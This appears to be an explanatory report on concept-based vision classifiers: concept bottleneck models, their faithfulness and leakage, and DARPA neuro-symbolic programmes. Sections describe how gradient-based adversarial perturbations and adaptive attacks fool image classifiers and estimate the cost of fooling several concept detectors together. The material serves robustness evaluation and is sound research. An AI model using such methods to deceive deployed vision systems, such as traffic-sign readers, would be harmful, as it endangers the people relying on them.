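# Vision systems that explain their outputs through language, geometry and physical concepts

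## What concept-based vision systems are and what is claimed for them

A concept-based vision system recognises things in an image that a person can name or measure, such as a colour, a part or a shape, and works out its answer from them. Most image classifiers go straight from pixels to a label, without intermediate steps that a person can read. Researchers have built concept-based systems that classify birds, check traffic signs, answer questions about scenes, explain the behaviour of a self-driving car and flag physically impossible events in video. Many of these systems belong to neuro-symbolic AI, a field in which neural networks produce symbols and explicit rules or programs reason over them.

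Designers claim that such systems explain themselves, detect anomalies and are harder to fool with doctored images. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that these systems can explain themselves because they work with symbols people already understand. It adds that symbolic components can help intrusion-detection systems catch new kinds of attack. A survey by Mumuni and Mumuni (2024), *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, concludes that models with built-in knowledge are more explainable and more resistant to attack. These claims cover a large and varied family of methods, and they mean little without definitions of "concept" and "attack" and a standard for what an explanation must do.

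### Concepts and grounding

Given a photograph of a stop sign, an ordinary classifier returns the label "stop sign" with a score. A concept-based classifier first returns "red", "octagonal" and the word STOP, then derives the label from them. This last step can use a small trained model, as in the concept bottleneck models that researchers first tried on bird photographs and X-rays, or hand-written logical rules, as in some traffic-sign checkers.

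Psychologists use "concept" for a mental category that groups things by their common features. *Help Me Identify* (2024) starts from that usage and narrows it for images, defining a visual concept as a visible attribute such as colour, shape, size, body part or texture. The systems in this report require a slightly wider definition, in which a concept is a property, part, relation or physical regularity that a person can name and check, and that the model uses as an intermediate quantity.

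The stop sign can be described with three kinds of concepts. Some come from language, such as "red" or the four letters on the plate. Others are geometric and can be checked with a ruler and protractor, such as eight equal sides, angles of 135 degrees, and a flat plate at a certain height on a post. The third kind are physical regularities, which show only over time. A sign continues to exist when a lorry passes in front of it, and it grows in the image as the car approaches. A system that tracks these regularities can flag a possible error if a sign appears in one video frame and is gone in the next.

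Grounding is the tie between a concept's name and what in the image makes the model report it. A detector for "octagonal" is well grounded if its score depends on the outline of a sign's plate, and badly grounded if it depends on the grey post underneath, which nearly always appeared with an octagon in the training photographs. The two detectors would give the same answers on ordinary photographs. *Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) includes grounding in its definition of a concept. Its concepts combine symbolic programs with neural networks, are tied to what an agent senses and does, and can be combined to solve tasks the agent has not met before. This ability to combine concepts is a large part of the appeal. A system with well-grounded concepts of "blue" and "octagon" should be able to describe a blue octagonal sign without having seen one.

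### How a network classifies, and how an attacker exploits it

Both kinds of classifier normally contain a neural network, so both have its weaknesses. A network consists of layers of simple units with weighted links between them. Defense Media Network's *DARPA and the Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* describes how one is trained. Each input unit receives the brightness of one piece of a photograph, signals pass from layer to layer, and the output unit that fires most strongly supplies the label. When the label is wrong, an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers and adjusts the weights slightly. After many labelled photographs, early layers respond to edges and later ones to larger features such as eyes or hubcaps. Nobody chooses these features. The network keeps whatever separates the classes in the training set, which may be the shape of an ear or a texture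 that has no name.

In symbols, the network is a function $f$, the image is a long list $x$ of pixel values, and $y$ is the correct label. A loss $L(f(x), y)$ measures how wrong the answer is. Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attack does the reverse: it holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

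$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L(f(x+\delta),\, y).$$

An adversarial example is an altered image $x+\delta$ that makes the model err. The norm $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change and must not exceed $\varepsilon$, which is usually set at a level people would hardly notice. A common norm is the largest change to any single colour value, so $\varepsilon = 8/255$ means that no value moves by more than eight steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Stickers on a real sign do not fit this definition because they change a few pixels a great deal, so researchers cap the area of the change instead. Mumuni and Mumuni trace the discovery of adversarial examples to Szegedy and colleagues, who added faint noise to a photograph of a truck and caused AlexNet, an early deep network, to label it an ostrich with high confidence.

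Attackers usually find $\delta$ with the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every pixel, how much the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one pass. The attacker moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims the total change to within $\varepsilon$, recomputes the gradient and repeats. An attacker who cannot see the weights can estimate the gradient by querying the model, or can prepare the image on a similar model and hope it also fools the target. Tiny changes suffice because they add up over many values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if changing each one raises the loss slightly, the sum can move the image across a decision boundary.

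Defences against this have a poor record, partly because they are easy to test badly. Suppose a designer rounds all pixel values before the network receives them. Rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so a standard attack stalls and the defence appears excellent. An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation and compute a useful gradient. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence, and testing against such attacks is the minimum for a credible claim. Robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that a model still classifies correctly, is informative only if the attack was adaptive. Mumuni and Mumuni similarly criticise conventional defences because training on adversarial examples protects only against the attacks used in training, and even there counter-attacks have succeeded. An adaptive attack on a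 concept-based system targets the concept detectors and the rules together, not only the final label.

Out-of-distribution robustness is accuracy under natural changes that the training set did not contain, such as snow on a stop sign, low sun, an odd camera angle or a branch across the letters. Snow changes the pixels far more than most adversarial perturbations do, but nobody chose it to make a particular model fail, while an attacker searches for the worst case. A system can therefore read snowy signs accurately and still misread one with a perturbation no driver would see, so evidence for one kind of robustness does not carry over to the other. Reports on concept-based systems often use "robust" for both.

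### What makes an explanation faithful

Some vision systems explain a label after the classifier has produced it, using a separate procedure that draws a heatmap over the image or a language model that writes a justification. In others, the explanation is a stage of the computation. Such a system derives the label "stop sign" from "red", "octagonal" and the word "STOP", and its explanation lists them.

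An explanation should be faithful, meaning that it names what determined the output. "It is a stop sign because it is red and octagonal" sounds right whatever the network did. One way to check it is to replace "red" with "blue" inside the model and see whether the label changes. If it never does, the label did not depend on redness.

*MIRACLE* (2024) is a DARPA-funded demonstration system with a chat interface. A user uploads an image, and the system returns a label and justifies it with heatmaps and named attributes. The user cannot tell from this output whether the attributes produced the label or only accompany it. The problem is sharper when explanations are in fluent prose. Multimodal language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) cites recent work arguing that such reasoning may not reflect the model's internal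 computation.

Including concepts in the computation helps make an explanation faithful but does not guarantee it. The score for "octagonal" may determine the label while responding to the post rather than the sign's shape. The explanation would then correctly describe how the model computed the label but mislead readers about what the model detected in the image. Scores can also contain information about the label that isn't part of the concept's meaning, which is called leakage. For example, the final step might get more information from a score of 0.83 for "red" than the fact that the sign is red. A built-in explanation therefore needs checks on both whether the concepts determine the label and whether they mean what their names suggest.

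### DARPA's third wave, ECOLE and ANSR

Much of the current vocabulary comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. In 2017 John Launchbury, then head of its Information Innovation Office, divided the history of AI into three waves. Experts wrote the rules of first-wave systems by hand. Second-wave systems learn statistical patterns from data. The third wave would combine both techniques in systems that, according to Defense Media Network, would explain their outputs and apply common sense. Academics adopted the phrase "third wave", and *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020) uses it for neural networks combined with logical reasoning. DARPA committed $2 billion to its broader AI Next campaign in 2018, according to *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), an article by a Forecast International analyst. The article is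 sympathetic to the idea of a third wave but said it had not yet fully arrived.

Environment-driven Conceptual Learning (ECOLE), one of two DARPA programmes that bear directly on vision, set out to build agents that learn concepts from language and images together with a human analyst. In the launch announcement, *Today’s Analysts Require More from Machines* (2022), DARPA said that existing systems could not grasp the properties and capabilities of objects and so failed on anything unfamiliar. It chose five teams. DARPA's *Class is in Session* (2023) describes a sensible test of grounding planned by one of them, Boston Fusion, which would remove a property from an image, such as the yellow of a banana or the treads of a tank, and measure how much the object's identity depended on it.

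DARPA now marks ECOLE as complete and lists no results on the programme's page. A search found no programme-wide evaluation. Individual teams did publish, and two of their papers report weaknesses in how models ground the concepts they use.

*Real Classification by Description* (Baron, Tankel and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a piece of text matches an image. A language model wrote descriptions of 200 bird species, and CLIP had to match photographs to them. The larger version of CLIP got 62.6% right when given only the species name and 64.0% when given both the name and the description. With only the description, its accuracy fell to 19.8%, or 3.6% when the descriptions were terser. The descriptions may be responsible for some of that drop, since even a person might not be able to tell two similar sparrows apart from a paragraph of text. A second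 test avoided this problem by giving CLIP six statements about one part of a bird, such as "red wings" and "green wings", of which one was true. CLIP chose correctly 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. GPT-4 with vision averaged between 72% and 81% on the same questions, depending on whether the attribute was colour, shape or size. Not every vision-language model shares CLIP's weakness, then, but many concept-based systems use CLIP or something like it as their concept detector.

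Models did no better with parts than with attributes. In *PARTONOMY*, Blume, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked models to say which parts of an object were visible and to outline each one. Their test set has about 1,000 images with 862 kinds of part, from the spraying rig of an agricultural aeroplane to the seating tube of a banana boat. The wrong answers differ from the right one by a few plausible parts, so a general idea of the object is not enough to choose correctly. LISA-13B, a model built to outline the things it mentions, scored 5.9% on overlap between its outlines and the true ones, where 100% is a perfect match. The researchers also found models naming parts they had learned from text, such as a fish's fin, whether or not the picture showed them. Their own model, PLUM, uses its earlier outlines when drawing the next, and after further training it was competitive with models trained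 on far more outlined images.

The other programme, ANSR, is about trust in autonomous machines. DARPA's call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), defines a system as trustworthy if it withstands adversarial and domain-informed perturbations, comes with evidence about safety and risk, and behaves predictably against a specification. DARPA's hypothesis is that machine learning fails partly because it cannot use background knowledge and treats every input as unrelated to the last. The call cites two precedents. In one, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of object positions and raised accuracy 30–40% above the baseline in several cases. In the other, learned control programs stayed free of crashes in an unfamiliar environment. As DARPA describes them, neither was a test against an attacker.

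DARPA planned a serious evaluation, in which a red team would attack the systems and their performance should drop by less than 5%. But DARPA applies that figure to "semantic variations", such as changes in which entities move through a scene and how, which is closer to out-of-distribution robustness than to robustness against a worst-case $\delta$. Two of the three experiments planned for the opening phase also assumed perfect perception, so they could show that the reasoning works when the concepts are right, but not when an attacker has made them wrong. The programme was to end with a live reconnaissance exercise, and DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as the tester.

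SRI, a Californian research institute, leads one of the ANSR teams and made the boldest promises, for a system it called TrinityAI. It said the system would combine deep networks with symbolic reasoning, cope with inputs outside its training, resist adversarial perturbations and give the rationale for its decisions. SRI also wrote that the system "must be impenetrable to adversarial manipulation", a strange standard given that DARPA's own call cites theoretical work according to which some vulnerability to adversarial examples is fundamental. The project page, SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)*, puts the funding at $5.4 million and now calls the system TrinityNS. Neither that page nor the programme page, DARPA's *ANSR*, lists any results, and a search found no published evaluation of TrinityAI or of ANSR as a whole. Forecast International reproduces budget figures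 for ANSR that total about $47 million over the fiscal years 2023 to 2026.

DARPA has also opened a newer programme on learning and reasoning, CLARA, in which it asks for "strong explainability to humans" based on logical proofs. A prospective bidder asked whether the proofs would be enough or whether teams should plan studies with people. DARPA replied in its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) that it did not expect the teams building the systems to need ethics-board submissions. If anyone tests whether people understand the explanations, it would therefore be the independent evaluators.

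### Why concepts might make a system harder to fool

Because there are so few programme results, the case for robustness rests mostly on an argument. Suppose an attacker wants a car to read a stop sign as a speed limit of 50. The attacker has to change only one label to fool an ordinary classifier, but fooling a concept-based classifier means changing "red", "octagonal" and "STOP" into a description of the speed limit sign, which is a white disc with a red rim and a number. If only the colour changes, the description matches no sign and the system can raise an alarm.

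Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, extend the idea from one object to a whole scene. They describe many current perception models as "simply pattern-matchers" and propose that the system also build a scene graph, which records objects and the relations between them. The system would check whether the whole graph makes sense, for example whether a sign is on a post and the post is beside a road, and treat an implausible graph as an indication of tampering. They propose this check instead of hardening the model against particular attacks.

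This works only if three conditions hold. First, the label must depend on the image only through what the concepts mean. If it also depends on a side path or on leakage, an attacker can change the label while every concept stays correct. Second, the rules must be strict enough that a partly changed description matches no label. Third, the system must respond safely to a mismatch. If a rule requires a sign to be red, octagonal and marked STOP, an attacker who only wants the sign to go unrecognised needs to change just one of those concepts. Without an alarm, the concept layer could make that attack easier.

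The argument depends mostly on the remaining premise, that changing several concepts consistently is harder than changing one label. This holds only if concept detectors do not fail together, which needs testing. An attacker searches for a perturbation that fools all the detectors at once, so multiplying their individual failure rates can underestimate the risk. For example, if three detectors fail independently, each on one in five random perturbations, all three will fail on fewer than one in a hundred, but that figure does not apply to a perturbation chosen to fool all three.

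A simplified calculation gives an idea of what he has to pay. For small changes each detector behaves roughly like a linear function, so there is a direction in pixel space that flips it most cheaply. Let $r$ be the size of the smallest change that flips one detector, measured as ordinary Euclidean length and taken to be equal for all, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the cheapest directions for two of them. Flipping both then costs

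$$r\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}.$$

If the directions coincide ($\rho = 1$), a perturbation of size $r$ flips both concepts. If they are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), the perturbation must be about 1.4 times as large. It becomes prohibitively large only when the directions oppose each other. With $k$ unrelated detectors the required size grows as $\sqrt{k}$, so flipping nine concepts takes a perturbation three times as large as flipping one. That would be useful protection, but far less than multiplying probabilities suggests. It also assumes that a single concept is as hard to flip as the label of an ordinary classifier, which may not hold.

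There are good reasons to suspect that detectors fail together. In many designs one network computes all the concept scores, so a perturbation that disturbs its inner layers disturbs every score. Training data can also link the detectors, because if red, octagonal and STOP always occur together, a network can learn one internal signal for "stop sign" and derive all three concepts from it. The ECOLE papers give evidence that this is a practical problem. If a model reports a fin because it has already recognised a fish, the fin is not independent evidence for the fish, and an attacker who changes the fish into something else may change the reported parts to match without attacking them separately. Detectors with separate networks, training data or sensors should be less likely to fail together. Testing this requires an adaptive attack on all the detectors and the consistency check at once,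 and a comparison between the $\varepsilon$ it needs and the $\varepsilon$ that defeats an ordinary classifier of similar clean accuracy.

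## Classifying birds through named concepts

Birdwatchers identify a species by its field marks, such as the colour of the bill or the pattern on the wings. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to predict such marks first and then predict the species from them. They used knee X-rays and Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers who were not birding experts had recorded 312 attributes for each photograph, and Koh and colleagues reduced these to 112 yes-or-no concepts. CUB has since become the standard benchmark for such models, so much of the evidence on whether their explanations are faithful concerns birds.

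They cleaned up the crowdworkers' answers by majority vote. If most photographs of crows were marked "black wings", they gave that label to every photograph of a crow, including those where the wings are hidden. Later researchers used the same labels, which led to several of the problems described below.

### Two steps, trained three ways

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) consists of two functions. The first, $g$, computes concept scores from the image, and the second, $f$, computes the label from the scores:

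$$c = g(x), \qquad y = f(c).$$

The concept scores form the bottleneck because $f$ receives only these scores, not the image. For birds, $g$ was Inception-v3, a network already trained on general photographs, and $f$ was a single linear layer.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the pair. In independent training, $g$ learns to reproduce the annotated concepts while $f$ learns to predict species from the annotated concepts, and the two meet only when the model is in use. Sequential training fits $g$ first and then trains $f$ on $g$'s predictions, so that $f$ can adapt to $g$'s usual mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

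$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big),$$

where the first term measures the error in the species, the second adds up the errors in the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. With $\lambda$ close to zero the model becomes an ordinary network whose "concepts" need not mean anything.

| Model | Species error | Concept error | Species error, new backgrounds |
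|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – | 62.7% |

The bottleneck therefore lowers accuracy on birds by two to seven percentage points. Joint training recovers most of the loss, but it does so by letting the species labels alter the concept scores. On X-rays, the bottleneck models graded arthritis slightly better than the ordinary network. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar bird accuracies, from 75.4% to 78.8%, with a different image network.

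The last column shows results from a test of out-of-distribution robustness. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for testing. The ordinary network had learned to rely on the scene and did worse than the CBMs. A concept such as "black wings" applies to many species, so it appeared with many scenes during training and was less strongly linked to any one of them. The CBMs still misclassified almost half the birds, and Koh and colleagues warn that the advantage depends on the concepts and on how the test images differ from the training images.

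### A prediction worked by hand

In this example, evening light makes a black-billed cuckoo's bill look yellow in a photograph. The example has only two species and five concepts, with invented numbers, but any concept bottleneck model (CBM) with a linear last layer does the same arithmetic. For each species, it multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the results.

| Concept | Score | Weight, black-billed | Contribution | Weight, yellow-billed | Contribution |
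|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow bill | 0.80 | −2.0 | −1.60 | +2.0 | +1.60 |
| Plain brown wings | 0.90 | +2.0 | +1.80 | +1.0 | +0.90 |
| White belly | 0.90 | +1.5 | +1.35 | +1.5 | +1.35 |
| Long tail | 0.70 | +2.0 | +1.40 | +2.0 | +1.40 |
| Large white tail spots | 0.20 | −1.0 | −0.20 | +1.0 | +0.20 |
| **Class score** | | | **2.75** | | **5.45** |

The model answers "yellow-billed cuckoo". If these were the only two species, the usual conversion of scores into probabilities would give that answer a probability of 94%. A user can see from the table that the bill caused the mistake. Setting "yellow bill" to 0 removes its contribution from both columns, and the scores become 4.35 for the black-billed cuckoo and 3.85 for the yellow-billed. The answer changes to the right species, with a probability of 62%.

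White belly and long tail add a lot to both cuckoos' scores, but by the same amount, so they don't affect the choice between the two. They would still appear in a list of the largest contributions to the winning species' score. Readers of such a list need to know which rival species the winner is being compared with.

### What happens when someone corrects a concept

Koh and colleagues saw this kind of correction, called an intervention, as the method's main attraction. They simulated an expert by replacing predicted concepts with annotated ones. On X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error in the arthritis grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. On birds, they corrected whole groups of concepts at once, such as all the wing colours. The species error fell substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups, partly because they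 picked the groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird in question.

Independent models gained most from correction, since their $f$ was trained on annotated concepts, the same kind of values that corrections supply. The sequential and joint bird models pass raw scores to $f$, and no raw score naturally means "certainly yes", so Koh and colleagues substituted the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for "yes" and the 5th for "no". A joint model that passed probabilities instead benefited more from corrections, but its error without them was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that passed raw scores. Corrections can also increase error, as they did slightly for one X-ray model trained jointly with a low $\lambda$.

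The bird experiment also favours the method because the simulated expert took its corrections from the majority-vote labels, which give each species a unique pattern of concepts. Every correction therefore revealed a little about the correct species. Koh and colleagues left out concepts that were not visible in the photograph. They call their results optimistic because real experts make mistakes and birds of the same species differ.

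### Concepts written by language models

Few datasets have concept labels for every training image. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers removed the need for these labels in stages. In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced post-hoc CBMs, which start from a trained network and leave it unchanged. The user supplies example images of a concept, and the method finds a corresponding direction in the network's feature space. A new image's position along that direction is its score for the concept. If the network is CLIP, a phrase can replace the example images, because CLIP represents text and images in the same space.

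In the same year, Yang and colleagues introduced LaBo, a method in which a language model writes the phrases. Given the name of a species, the model lists what the bird looks like, and CLIP scores a photograph against each phrase. Oikarinen and colleagues extended this to networks other than CLIP with label-free CBMs, which use CLIP's scores as the training labels for a new concept layer.

These models lost little accuracy. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 everyday categories, LaBo reached 78.9% and a label-free CBM 75.4%, compared with 80.2% for a plain linear classifier on CLIP's features, according to figures collected in *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao et al., 2026).

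A language model writes its list of concepts without access to the images, so it may include properties that no photograph shows, such as "loud" or "spicy". De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" among the concepts for a set of skin-lesion images. CLIP is also poor at recognizing attributes, as the bird test by Baron and colleagues showed.

### Concepts taken from the network itself

Newer methods reverse the order: they first find the features a trained network already uses, then name them. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) did this for CLIP, naming each feature after the closest text, and *Concepts from Representations* (2026) adds a multimodal language model that summarises what the most typical images have in common. De Santis and colleagues, at the Politecnico di Milano and MIT, extended the approach to any image classifier with their Mechanistic CBM (M-CBM).

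Their tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder. This small network receives the classifier's internal features $a$, converts them into a list of unit activations $h$, and reconstructs the features from that list as $\hat a$. Training minimises

$$\|a - \hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|h\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to represent each image with few active units. Ideally, each unit then responds to one recognisable thing.

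GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, names each unit. It receives ten images that activate the unit strongly, with the relevant region highlighted, and ten that do not activate it, five of which are chosen for their similarity to the first ten. It must not use class names. De Santis and colleagues treat the resulting name as a hypothesis, so they have GPT-4.1 mark about 1,000 images per concept as showing it or not, and train a new concept layer on those labels instead of using the autoencoder's units as the bottleneck. They used 278 concepts for CUB, which comes to about $44 at the prices they give.

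To keep explanations short, they count how many concepts it takes to account for 95% of the total contribution to a class score, ignoring plus and minus signs. For the black-billed cuckoo in the example above, the contributions add up to 6.35 and the four largest to 6.15, so the count is four. They then adjust the last layer until the average count is five. MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes this as a limit of five concepts per prediction. That overstates the restriction, because five is an average and any other concepts can contribute the remaining 5%.

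At that setting, the M-CBM identified 73.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 76.7% for the original network, 69.1% for the best rival CBM and 58.1% for a label-free CBM. On ImageNet it reached 72.2%, four percentage points below the original network. Such a model also lets users trace an error to a concept and correct it. In one skin-lesion case, the M-CBM wrongly diagnosed basal cell carcinoma because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero produced the right diagnosis.

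The Concept Foundation Model (CFM), which Wittenmayer and colleagues developed at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, applies a sparse autoencoder to each small patch of an image so that it can show where a concept is active. The model first averages CLIP's noisy patch features over patches that look alike. The autoencoder has 8,192 units and uses about 12 per patch. Training also requires the first units to reconstruct the features on their own, so the units tend to be ordered from general concepts to details.

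CFM arranges its concepts in a hierarchy based on which ones occur together. If "turtle" is active in almost every patch where "turtle shell" is active, "turtle" becomes the parent. The method also uses the parent to name the child, because a direction that represents a detail is hard to match to a word on its own. Five crowdworkers rated each of about 1,000 concepts, and they found more than half mostly or completely consistent. With a linear classifier on top, CFM reached 78.9% on ImageNet. It can also support other tasks, such as captioning, where the researchers removed "cake" from one picture's description while keeping the drink.

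Jonas Fischer, who heads the research group, says in idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026) that understanding a decision lets people check whether a model is "correct for the right reasons". The same check applies to the concepts.

### How a concept score can give away the species

Suppose two species both have white bellies, and $g$ gives "white belly" a score of about 0.91 for photographs of the first and 0.87 for photographs of the second. Both scores mean "yes". But the last layer can learn weights that make the first species' class score exceed the second's by

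$$100\,(c - 0.89),$$

which is +2 when $c = 0.91$ and −2 when $c = 0.87$. Converted into probabilities, that gives the right species 88% confidence in both cases. The explanation offered to the user is "white belly" each time, which is true of both birds and cannot be why the model told them apart.

This is leakage, and it also makes interventions unreliable. If an expert confirms that the belly is white and sets the score to 1, the difference becomes 11, and the model predicts the first species with near certainty, regardless of which bird is in the picture.

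Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) and Havasi and colleagues (2022) showed that graded concept scores can carry information about the label that yes-or-no concepts lack. Havasi's group proposed rounding every score to 0 or 1, which stops the scores from carrying extra information in this way. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) review this work and measure the effect of rounding in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They trained a CBM on the crowdworkers' original answers for each photograph, then fitted a new linear classifier to its concept scores. The classifier identified 57% of birds from the graded scores and 52% from the rounded ones.

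With majority-vote labels, rounding made almost no difference, but the model may still have leakage. Eight yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish 256 species, and the majority vote gives each species its own pattern across 112. A network can therefore identify the species by any means and then output that species' pattern as its concept scores, which the last layer decodes back into the species.

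Some designs let information bypass the scores. Concept embedding models, a popular variant, represent each concept by a list of numbers but show the user a single score for each. Saralajew and colleagues found that one such model identified 76.9% of birds, while a classifier given only the displayed scores identified 69.7%. With per-photograph labels, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. An explanation based on the displayed scores therefore leaves out part of what determined the classification.

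Saralajew and colleagues also tested how well classifiers could identify birds from the crowdworkers' answers about each photograph, without the image. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas CBMs usually reach more than 70%. The crowdworkers made mistakes, and a network may detect finer distinctions than tick-box answers can record, so 37.5% is a rough guide rather than an upper limit. Even so, the gap is too large to attribute to the named concepts without further evidence.

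The standard test uses majority-vote labels, which agree with the per-photograph answers in only 82% of cases, so a model that correctly identified the marks visible in each picture would score about 82%. CBMs score around 95%, which they can do only by predicting marks typical of the species, whether or not the photograph shows them.

Espinosa Zarlenga has defended some leakage, arguing that a list of concepts is often incomplete and that a model without the missing information would be less accurate and harder to correct. Saralajew and colleagues accept this for CUB. It is a good argument for keeping the extra information in the model, but a user who receives only the list of concepts still doesn't learn that the model used it.

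### Whether scores respond to the right part of the bird

A score for "striped wing" should depend on the wing. Margeloiu and colleagues, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), tested this with saliency methods, which estimate how much each pixel influences a score. In their examples from CUB, scores for wing pattern and leg colour depended on the whole bird. They also reported that joint training puts information about the species into the concept scores.

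Tests that cover up part of the image are more direct, and Saralajew and colleagues cite two. When Raman and colleagues masked either the relevant region or an irrelevant one, concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 points in both cases. When Jeon and colleagues deleted a concept's region, the scores of label-free CBMs kept 87–90% of their value.

In their own version of this test, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept refers to. The concept embedding model's score for that concept, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.034 on average, barely more than after blurring a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, so the blurred part clearly influenced the label even though the concept scores changed little.

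One remedy is to compute each concept score from a single small square of the image, as Saralajew and colleagues did. They then measured how well a linear classifier could recover the species from the scores. The classifier was right 72% of the time with scores from an ordinary network, which uses the whole image. Its accuracy fell to 43% with squares of 33 by 33 pixels, close to what true concepts support, and to 16% with squares of 9 by 9. Most of the information about species in ordinary concept scores thus came from outside the small area where the mark should be. However, small squares miss shapes and patterns, and concept accuracy fell from 96% to 90% at 33 pixels and to 76% at 9. Training the 33-pixel model jointly on concepts and species raised the classifier's accuracy from 43% to 55% but reduced concept accuracy to 71%.

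Even in the models with small squares, the highest score for a concept was often in the wrong square. With majority-vote labels, the highest score was near the head 80% of the time for head concepts, but near the body only 18% of the time for body concepts. The head identifies the species well, and because all photographs of a species have the same labels, it also predicts the tail and wing concepts. Training on per-photograph labels raised the body figure to 46%, but the head figure fell to 59%. The figures for tail and leg concepts remained low, at 8% and 4%.

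If the wing, body and tail detectors all respond to the head, an attacker may be able to fool all three with one change to the head. The security argument in the previous section depends on the attacker having to fool several concept detectors separately.

CFM's patch-by-patch heatmaps address the same fault but do not guarantee a fix. In a network like CLIP, each patch exchanges information with all the others before the autoencoder receives it. A concept can therefore be active in the patch that shows the wing because of information from the head. For a given picture, one could test this by covering the head and checking whether the wing concept changes.

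### What random concepts reveal

To test whether accuracy depends on the meaning of the concepts, De Santis and colleagues replaced them with random words in VLG-CBM, a 2024 method in which an object detector looks for each concept in the training images. On CUB, the model still came close to the original network's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per prediction. The method searches for a concept only in images of the classes that a language model has assigned it to, so even a random word becomes a label for its class.

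Searching for each concept in all images removed this fault. Accuracy then dropped for both real and random words, and real words did slightly better when the model could use few concepts. M-CBM did clearly better with real concepts than with random words when predictions used three to five concepts on average, but this advantage disappeared at ten or more. Limiting the number of concepts therefore partly remedies leakage, and comparisons at ten or more concepts provide little evidence about whether the names are meaningful. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that random words still perform far better than chance.

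Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain why meaningless concepts can preserve a network's classifications. Suppose a network describes each image with just two numbers, and for one photograph they are 3 and 1. If one meaningless concept is the sum of the numbers and another is the first minus twice the second, their scores are 4 and 1. Anyone who knows these definitions can solve the two equations to recover 3 and 1, then classify the image exactly as the original network would.

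The general result has the same form. Assume that the network's features $a$ lie in a flat subspace with $m$ dimensions, so that $a = Uz$ for some list $z$ of $m$ numbers, and that the original classifier applies a linear layer $W_g$ to them. Draw a random matrix $P$ that defines $K \ge m$ concepts, with scores $c = \sigma(Pa)$, where $\sigma$ is any function that can be inverted. Then

$$a = U(PU)^{\dagger}\sigma^{-1}(c),$$

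where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, which here solves the system of equations for $z$. Applying $W_g$ to this $a$ gives the original prediction for every image. When the model passes raw scores, $\sigma$ drops out and the whole reconstruction collapses into a single linear layer, which is what most CBMs have as their last step. A post-hoc CBM can therefore match the original network exactly with concepts that mean nothing, and its accuracy is no evidence that its concepts are faithful.

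Real features often lie close to a curved surface of low dimension rather than exactly in a flat subspace, and Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that a moderate number of random concepts should be enough there too. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 categories, post-hoc CBMs did only marginally better with real concepts than with the same number of random ones. The reconstruction usually needs many concepts at once, so a limit of about five makes it harder. CFM's classifier has thousands of concepts, many more than the features they come from. Its accuracy on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence of what the concepts mean, and the crowdworkers' ratings are better evidence.

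Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the concepts directly on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, whose true concepts are known. They trained concept detectors in several ways and compared two final classifiers, one trained on the detectors' scores and one that applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into labels. Both classifiers should label the images correctly if the detectors are right.

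| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, a quarter of them flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Object detector (VLG-CBM) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

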